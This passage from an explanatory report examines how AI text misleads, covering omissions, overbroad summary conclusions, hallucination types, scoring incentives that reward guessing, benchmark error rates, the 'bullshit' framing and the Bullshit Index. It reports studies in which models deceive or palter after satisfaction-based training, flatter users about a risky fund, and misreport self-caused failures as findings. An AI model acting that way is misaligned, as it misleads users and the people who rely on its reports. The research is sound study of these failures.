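| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average note contained roughly three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. They stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, which is true of any one error, but omissions were about nine times as numerous. A reviewer who checks only what a note contains would miss most of the errors that could affect the patient.

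These figures need some caution. One missing fact may take up several sentences of a conversation, which would inflate the count of omissions. The totals also combine results from good and bad prompts, the only model was GPT-4, and the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving. Other medical studies had similar results. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which covers advice on strokes, single models had an average omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. A system of cooperating agents lowered these rates to 24.5% and 20.6%, but omissions were still more common. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found both kinds of error in summaries of 100 visits, and its results suggest they tend to occur in different parts of the text.

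Selective emphasis is harder to count. Suppose that five trials of the supplement exist and only one was favourable. "In one trial, people who took it reported less anxiety" is true, and so is every detail a reviewer might look up, but most readers would conclude that the evidence is good. Shi and colleagues give the related example of a genuine citation used out of context. They warn that a system which misled people strategically might prefer true statements of this sort, because simple fact-checking does not catch them. (The usual word for doing this deliberately is "paltering".)

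### Conclusions wider than the source

A summary can also keep the main finding and drop the limits on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways of widening a conclusion:

- dropping the quantity, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general
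- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study becomes what happens
- turning a finding into a recommendation

According to one original abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Text generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but omitted the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

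Summaries by six of the ten models contained wide conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Of the medical abstracts, 20% contained a wide conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles, while the odds of a wide conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

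Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a rise from 20% to 89% multiplies the odds by about 32 but the probability by only about 4.5. The abstract's phrase for the comparison with the experts, "nearly five times more likely", therefore overstates the difference in how often readers would meet a broad conclusion.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and broadened fewer conclusions with this prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might cause it, as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this.

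The study counts changes in wording, and not all of them would mislead anyone. One of its examples is a summary with "is associated" where the original had "was associated", in a sentence linking weight-loss surgery to less cancer. Few readers would form a false belief because of that change. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the summaries only with the original texts and did not check whether the wider conclusions were true, so they measured faithfulness, not factuality. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the models differed so much that it is risky to apply its rates to current ones.

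Broad conclusions belong with misleading truths because they often can't be called false. "Children like sweets" is unclear because it may mean some children, most or all, and a child who hates sweets does not refute it. A reader can take "safe and effective" to cover every patient, while the writer can defend it as a remark about the typical patient.

### Borderline cases

**A correct answer to the wrong reading.** The experiment by Wen and colleagues included a question about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, the report dealt mainly with people who cough up blood, and its coverage of the original question fell from 83% to 42%. It is unclear whether that report would count as an error if a user had typed the shorter question with a tonsil patient in mind.

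Whether an answer to a misread question is false or only misses the point depends on whether it states its own subject. A report that says "in patients who cough up blood" makes a true claim about those patients, and an attentive reader can see that it misses the point. A one-word answer takes its meaning from the question. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version, so the name of the 1982 actress is a false answer for someone who meant the 2014 film. The model made an unintentional error on that person's reading, although the same name would have been right for another user. This is a good reason for models to state their assumptions, even though Wen and colleagues found that reports with stated assumptions often lost more coverage than reports without them. They suggest that agents may notice the gap mainly when the question is especially unclear. A coverage score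 also doesn't measure whether the reader can see the mismatch.

**Caveats behind links.** Suppose the library summary had included the deadline for returns, but only behind a link marked "terms". The text would then be complete, but Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that readers would believe much the same thing, since the link to the definitions barely helped. They also cite an earlier survey in which participants opened such a link only one time in eight. If a true statement counts as misleading when it leaves readers with a false belief, adding a caveat that few of them see does not stop it from misleading.

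A deployer may be less to blame if the information was there and adults chose not to read it, but that does not change what most readers will believe. It is also a weak excuse when the remedy is as easy as moving a date into the sentence it qualifies. The evidence is indirect, though, because these experiments were about the meaning of probability words, and people may look harder for a caveat when their own money or health depends on it.

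A user who asks for a two-sentence summary has accepted the loss of most of the detail, so it would be unfair to count every omission as an error. But a length limit does not determine which facts must be left out. Asgari and colleagues compared several prompts, two of which asked for "ultra-concise" notes. The first produced 24 major omissions in 25 notes, and the second produced only 10. The second prompt also told the model to be highly detailed and to include every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever. Another prompt that asked for extreme brevity produced no major omissions in 25 notes. The prompts differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped, but the request for brevity clearly did not make the major omissions necessary. It does reasonably excuse the minor ones, which made up 83% of the total.

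### Whether omission is an error when nobody said what to include

Every summary omits nearly everything in its source, so a critic can always name something missing. If nobody said beforehand what the summary had to contain, a reviewer who objects to an omission seems to be inventing a rule after seeing the result. Asgari and colleagues partly concede this point, saying that the best omission rate depends on the context, the quality of the input and the reader.

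A request usually has a purpose that both sides understand. A doctor who asks for a consultation note does not have to explain that it should include allergies. Because such notes normally record allergies, a reader may take a note that mentions none to mean that the patient has none. If the patient does have allergies, the omission has caused a false belief, much as a false sentence would. If the note leaves out the patient's holiday plans, the reader doesn't learn about them but forms no false belief.

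This suggests a rule for cases without instructions. An omission is an error if someone using the text for its obvious purpose would infer something false from it, and would have acted differently had they known the missing fact. The library's deadline meets both conditions, but the cost of the repairs meets neither. Under this rule, the same text can also be acceptable to one reader and misleading to another. A staff member who only wants to know which days to take off doesn't need the deadline.

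Applying the rule can take expert knowledge of the subject. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's description of how engineers had tested an array of microphones. A model developer and an expert in the field both noticed that something important was missing, but only the expert could identify it as the main test, which had led to most of the engineers' later improvements.

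When the purpose is not obvious, the user has to state it, and it is hard to count an omission against the model if the model could not have predicted that the information was needed. Even a short instruction can remove much of the guesswork. The better prompts in the study by Asgari and colleagues included an instruction always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. A note that doesn't mention allergies then visibly breaks the instruction, and a reviewer can check "no known allergies" against the transcript.

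## Unintentionally wrong content

Most hallucinations are unintentional errors. For example, an AI-generated note might record "no known allergies" for a patient who told the doctor about a reaction to penicillin. The statement is clear but false. Neither the doctor nor the software vendor wanted the error, and usually nothing suggests that the model produced it deliberately.

### Six forms of error

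The library notice can illustrate the main forms. According to the notice, the library would be closed from 3 to 14 March, and items could be returned without a fine until 21 March.

| Form | What the chatbot writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the source | "The library is closed until 24 March." | The notice gives 14 March |
| Adding to the source | "You can leave returns in the box by the side door." | The notice mentions no box, and the library removed it years ago |
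| Fabrication | "See the council's report, *Repairing Our Libraries*." | No such report exists |
| Outdated fact | "The library normally closes at eight." | It did until January, but now closes at six |
| Faulty reasoning or arithmetic | "The library will be closed for 11 days." | 3 to 14 March is 12 days, counting both ends |
| Repeating a wrong source | "You can return loans without a fine until 12 March." | Someone misprinted 21 as 12 in the notice itself |

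AI-generated text is unfaithful when it contradicts its source or adds to it. Text that copies a misprint from its source is faithful but still false, as was Google's AI Overview when it repeated an April Fool's story about bees.

Sometimes the only source for checking an answer is the question itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1. The paper treats this as a contradiction of the user's prompt, though it is also a counting error. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters unusually hard for them.

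Fabrications tend to be specific. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three plausible titles, each with a different university and year. None of the titles or years was right. Lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that were invented in the same way. A false birthday differs slightly, because the person and the date both exist and only the link between them is made up, but the model has filled a gap in its knowledge in much the same way.

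AI-generated text can include claims that were once true but are now outdated. A model's training text ends at some date, and without a newer source the model relies on what people wrote before then. Many old pages may support an outdated claim, so a reviewer who finds several of them learns little without checking their dates.

Faulty reasoning is harder to spot because every fact in it can be correct. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. Checking the 22% figure would not have revealed this error, because the figure was correct.

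A response can also contain correct reasoning but end with the wrong answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In other cases, a model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle, although the question had changed the detail on which that solution depends.

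### Why true training text still leads to false output

Kalai and colleagues show that false training text can't fully explain false output. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) refines their argument. Their mathematics concerns the *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had any further training on ratings or tests.

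The main idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Someone who can't tell real birthdays from made-up ones can't reliably state real ones either. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test with the question "Is it valid?" (IIV for short) and use the base model to answer it. The result needs a few definitions:

- **V** and **E** are the valid and the erroneous texts among all plausible ones. "I don't know" belongs to V. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
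- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- **err_iiv** is the share of mistakes on the IIV test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half are random picks from E. The model "accepts" a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

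The bound is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The model can fail the test by accepting a false text or by rejecting a valid one, and the proof follows from these two cases. If the model accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the model rejects a valid text, it has given that text too little probability. When δ is small, the total probability of the rejected texts is still about right, so other rejected texts must have the probability that the valid ones lack. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest goes to errors. In both cases, an error in recognising texts leads to about twice as much error in generating them.

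The bound is useful only if δ is small, as we can expect it to be in a base model. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions of the training text, which is the purpose of this stage. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't refute the bound, because its δ is very large, which makes it a bad model of how people write.

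### The birthday case

Take a person about whose birthday the model has no information, and leave "I don't know" aside. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the valid half, which makes err_iiv 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound gives

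err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

A blind guess at a birthday is in fact wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

A real base model learns some birthdays and not others. The lower bound on its error rate depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of birthday examples in the training data that concern a person whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus δ (the model's calibration error) and two small corrections. One correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the other shrinks as the amount of training text grows. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

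The number of facts a model has seen only once is a sign of how many it has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a fifth of the birth announcements someone has read concern people who came up only once, then roughly a fifth of the next ones will probably concern people who have not come up at all, and the reader can only guess at their birthdays. Models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries.

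The estimate can also be close to the actual error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate about equal to the singleton rate, and they cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support this relationship.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

Developers train base models further, partly so that they say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing.

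A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that the tester wants an answer only when the model is more than t sure of it, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one. A model with confidence c can then expect to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. When t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. An answer with 80% confidence then gains 0.2 points on average, while one with 60% confidence loses 0.6, so a model with 60% confidence does better to abstain. The penalty is 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9.

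Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the penalty can matter. The scores with penalties in the table below are calculated from the percentages Kalai and colleagues reported.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
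| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, though more than three-quarters of its answers are false. Anything more than a very small penalty for wrong answers puts the other model ahead. Both models would still have scored higher under these penalties by answering nothing, but nobody had told them that wrong answers would lose points.

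When instructed to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong. When it was allowed to abstain, it gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining is better for someone checking a drug dose, though perhaps not for someone playing a quiz.

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. In their experiment, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer trying to top an ordinary accuracy ranking would not use it. When the question included a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same method raised every model's score. GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

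Few tests work like this. Of the ten influential benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no real credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave very little, and under its instructions "I don't know" could even score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

### Objections and limits

The evidence for the role of scoring is mostly indirect. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a cautious model, but the researchers didn't train a model under that rule to see whether it would make fewer errors. GPT-5-mini is something of a counterexample. It declined 63% of the questions although the popular benchmarks penalise declining, so its developer must have cared about something besides those benchmarks. Scoring rules probably push developers towards building models that guess, but don't force them to. Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which,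 like any developer, is free to train its models with whatever penalty it likes.

When penalties of 3 and 9 points were written into the question, all four models abstained more often but still scored below zero unless they used the extra consistency check. They were still not well calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right.

The bound applies less widely than the title of the 2025 paper suggests, because it covers base models, and most people use products that have had further training and can often search the web. Kalai and colleagues accept this and describe hallucination as a result of training and incentives, not as an unavoidable defect. They reply that some questions, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, will stay unanswerable however good the search is, and that a model must still either guess or decline to answer.

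The bound is also of little use when there are few ways to be wrong. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1, and subtracting it leaves nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which traces errors to models too simple for their task. Their example is an old type of model that predicts the next word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

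The argument from rare facts doesn't easily explain invented references. Authors, libraries and other scholars mention most publications repeatedly, so few of them should be singletons, yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't predict one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

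The theory does not cover outdated facts or copied mistakes, because it assumes that the training text is true. Real training text contains errors, which should make the model's errors more frequent, but the bound does not show by how much.

Open rubrics also have a practical problem, because users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model that follows stated thresholds well might still judge badly when to answer if the user states none. The scoring also has only three categories (right, wrong and no answer), with none for a reply like "I'd guess 1987, but check", which is often the most useful.

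### How often current models err

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. These figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects, and they are easy to misread. They don't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which is roughly

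wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

A model can therefore have a high rate and make few mistakes. For example, if a model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10, its rate is 60%. A model that knows 40 answers and guesses wrongly on 30 of the other 60 has a rate of only 50%, but it gives five times as many false answers. Astra is closer to the first model than its rate suggests, since Artificial Analysis found that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew more of the answers. Astra's rate still means that when it lacks a fact, it makes one up more often than not, as we would expect from the argument about scoring.

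Models do much better when they have documents to work from. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, asked models questions that the supplied documents could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Documents probably help in part because a model can check whether a document contains an answer more easily than it can check whether it ever learned one.

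**Consistency.** Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often each model would answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest of the 18, at 18.6%.

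Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97.8% of the time, as Astra was, and its errors are independent, it has about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting 16 answers in a row right. Astra did far better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it failed nearly every time, and it almost never failed the others. Allowing four tries at a question instead of one raised its success only from 97.8% to 97.9%. This makes the model predictable, but it also means that asking again will seldom expose its mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from answers that varied.

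These results don't give an error rate for ordinary text, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. Volunteers working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did, but the researchers did not ask them to repeat the questions or answer the variants.

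Epoch AI judges models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026) tested newer models in the November round and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard for employees.

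However, the missing 35% does not measure the rate of false claims. One of the October failures was a chart by Fable 5.1 that had too much information to be readable, which is not a factual error. Epoch had also dropped a simple charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful but also keeps scores down.

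**News.** A 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing faults. The models tested are now old. The two figures overlap, and a sourcing fault doesn't always mean the news is wrong, since an assistant can report an event correctly but credit the wrong newspaper.

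Some experienced users see much less of a problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is one person's impression, formed mainly with Claude Fable 5.2, but it can be consistent with a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. To tell strong models apart, a knowledge test has to include facts they lack, but everyday requests seldom depend on such facts.

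### Why the rates cannot be compared

Even a single set of results can produce very different error rates, and a company could truthfully advertise any of them. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, and to 57% of the questions it chose to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate as a share of the questions a model did not get right, which gives 25%.

The published rates differ in more than the denominator:

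| Test | What counts as a failure | Out of what | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A wrong answer where the model could have abstained | Questions not answered correctly | Factual questions on many subjects |
| Signal65 | An invented answer | Questions that the documents can't answer | Questions about supplied documents |
| Kelly and colleagues | One or more failures in 16 tries | Groups of four similar questions | Easy for people, but some model had failed them |
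| Hong and colleagues | An unmet requirement, factual or not | Requirements for an employee's work | Real tasks, minus one that a model could already do |
| EBU and BBC | A significant problem, including poor sourcing | Whole answers | Questions about the news |

The same set of reports can have very different error rates depending on whether a tester counts false claims or reports that contain at least one. If 2% of the claims are false and the errors fall independently, about 33% of reports with 20 claims will contain a false claim (1 − 0.98^20).

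These rates also give little weight to how serious each error is. To learn how often its product misleads people, a deployer has to check a sample of the product's answers, count the claims in them, and record separately which false claims could have hurt someone.

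## Indifference to truth and lying by the AI system

When a language model gives a wrong birthday, calling it a mistake assumes that the model was trying to give the right one. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think language models are indifferent to truth. Other researchers have found models making claims that contradict what the same models treat as true elsewhere, which looks more like lying.

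### Bullshit as a technical term

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in a 1986 essay. Bullshitters pay no attention to the truth, unlike liars, who care about it because they want to keep people from it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town he is visiting that its people make it wonderful. This may well be true, but he doesn't know or care whether it is, or whether anyone believes it, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's view that such a speaker has to deceive us about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

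The post introduces an article by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), who argue that ChatGPT and similar programs produce bullshit in this sense. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers build a language model to produce text that resembles human writing, not to represent the world accurately.
2. If the model has no intentions, it has no intention of conveying the truth.
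3. If it does have intentions, they follow from its design, so it aims to be convincing and not to be accurate.
4. In either case, the model is indifferent to whether its output is true.

This view is consistent with chatbots often being right, since human bullshitters also say many true things, partly because the truth is convincing. The three philosophers also dislike the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has briefly malfunctioned. In their view, the model does the same thing whether its answer is right or wrong. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes the same case for general readers.

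Hicks and colleagues distinguish two forms of bullshit because a system without intentions can't hide its purpose. *Soft* bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while *hard* bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They are confident that chatbots produce the soft form. They suggest more tentatively that a chatbot may also produce the hard form, if its function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention to pass for one.

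### Two replies

Fisher objects that the argument proves too much if models have no minds. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Likewise, if a model has no intentions, then perhaps it doesn't *say* anything, and so can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

Fisher's solution is to drop mental states from the definition. "Mindless bullshitting" is producing a statement in response to a request for facts without first assessing whether the statement is true. A model that only predicts the next word does this all the time. A model does not do this if it checks its draft against other sources or passes a calculation to a program that can do it properly, even if the sources are bad and the answer is wrong. If looking up a source counts as an assessment, Google's AI Overview may not have been bullshitting by this definition when it repeated the April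 Fool's story about bees.

Fisher's test shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a system checks anything. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same request by saying that no such incident was on record. Other users could still get false stories from similar requests, even though the second reply made it look as though ChatGPT had started to check its answers.

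Another reply is that models do track the truth to some extent. The argument that they are indifferent to it infers what a model tracks from what developers train it to do, and these can differ. Predicting text about capital cities is easier for a model that has learned which city is the capital of which country. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found differences in models' internal states between well-known true statements and false ones.

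This doesn't fully answer the charge, because a model could represent the truth internally and still produce output that doesn't depend on it. But it makes the charge something researchers can test, by comparing what a model represents as true with what it writes.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure of this kind. For each of a set of statements, they record

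- **p**, the model's belief, which is the probability it gives to "yes" when someone asks it directly whether the statement is true;
- **y**, its claim to the user, which is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false.

The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. For a yes-or-no claim, the correlation is

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

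Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model presents as true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it presents as false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it presents as true.

Suppose that a shop's chatbot answers questions about whether four vacuum cleaners have a certain filter. Its beliefs that they do are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so σ is about 0.316. The index depends on which of them it tells customers have the filter:

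| Pattern | Cleaner A (0.9) | Cleaner B (0.7) | Cleaner C (0.3) | Cleaner D (0.1) | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Overselling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Indifferent | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Inverted | No | No | Yes | Yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |

For the sincere chatbot, the average belief is 0.8 for the "yes" answers and 0.2 for the "no" answers, which gives r = (0.6/0.316) × 0.5 ≈ 0.95. The inverted chatbot has the same low index, because someone who reliably states the opposite of the truth has to keep close track of it. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to tell the two apart, reading a correlation near +1 as sincerity and one near −1 as systematic lying. The index also distinguishes an honest mistake, in which the claim follows a false belief, from a claim made regardless of belief.

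If the chatbot answers "yes" about all four cleaners, there is no μ₀ and the index is undefined, although a seller who says yes to everything is a clear example of a bullshitter. The overselling chatbot gets a fairly low index even though one of its four answers is a sales pitch that contradicts its belief. Lying only when it is profitable may therefore barely raise the index.

### What training for satisfied users does

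Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop, Marketplace, to study how training affects truthfulness. A customer sees only the prices of three products and asks the assistant which of them have a particular feature. The assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers varied this table so that the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, was listed as lacking it, or had no entry for it. They then compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings and in this case rewarded them for satisfying the user immediately.

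For Llama-3-8b, the share of conversations in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant's table said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for the older Llama-2-7b were similar. Users were happier too, and more than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top rating.

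In one example, the table listed a quick-start button for two of three microwave ovens and had no entry for the button on the cheapest. The untrained model reported this, while the trained one told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest. The claim about the cheapest oven was unsupported but could have been true, because the table didn't rule it out. Liang and colleagues call both unsupported claims like this one and claims that contradict the table "deceptive". The 67.9% figure is the stronger evidence of the two, because in those cases the table gave the assistant the right answer.

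The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model's claims came to depend less on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This fits Frankfurt's idea better than the usual picture of hallucination, in which the model lacks the fact. It also supports the reply that models can track truth, since otherwise the model would have had little truthfulness to lose.

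Liang and colleagues also claim that training increased deception more when the fact was unknown than when it was known to be negative, but this depends on the measure. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold for unknown facts and 16-fold for negative ones, but the percentage of positive claims rose about fourfold for unknown facts and nearly sixfold for negative ones.

Misleading customers with true statements, known as paltering, can harm them more than false claims do. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of what customers chose. Before training, paltering and unverified claims reduced it by about the same amount. After training, the effect of paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while that of unverified claims barely changed. In one conversation, the trained model recommended a cheap vacuum cleaner that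 "may meet your requirement" for a filter and praised its bagless design. It mentioned a more expensive vacuum as "also a great option" but didn't say that this one definitely had the filter.

These experiments show how a reward for immediate satisfaction can change a small model's behavior, but not how often commercial assistants behave the same way, since their developers can also reward accuracy. The researchers also tested larger models from several companies, using different methods. When they told these models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, all four kinds of language they looked for became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, paltering and unverified claims.

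People agree only slightly about which answers contain these four kinds. Ten participants judged each of 30 scenarios for each kind. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.03 for vague qualifiers to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. A model did the labelling, and it matched the majority of the participants in 70% to 90% of cases. In a second study, 89% to 96% of individual judgments agreed with the model, but the participants had read its reasoning first, which probably influenced them.

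The low agreement affects the claims about rhetoric and paltering much more than the figures of 84.5% and 67.9%, because those figures come from checking a definite claim about one feature against a table.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. For example, a model may call a supplement well tested because the user already believes in it. The usual explanation is that people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on these ratings makes such answers more likely, even if nobody intends it.

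Liang and colleagues treat sycophancy as a kind of bullshit. Their test scenarios include leading questions. In one, an AI financial adviser was selling a fund that its instructions described as risky, with opaque strategies. When the user remarked that the risks presumably weren't a concern, GPT-4o-mini didn't quite agree, but it made the assumption easier to keep by replying that every investment carries some risk and that the opacity gave the fund "flexibility".

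Sycophancy is hard to see in ordinary use because a sycophantic answer can be true. If most users are right, a model that always agrees with them will usually be right too. Its claims will then mostly match its beliefs, so its Bullshit Index will be low even though the user's opinion determines every answer. The index measures whether claims and beliefs are correlated, not whether one causes the other. Rewording the request to express a different opinion, as with the supplement claim, is a better test, because an answer that changes with the user's opinion is sycophantic whichever version is correct.

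Even when a sycophantic answer is false and the model had better information, it is a lie only if the agreement is a means to some end.

### What it takes to lie

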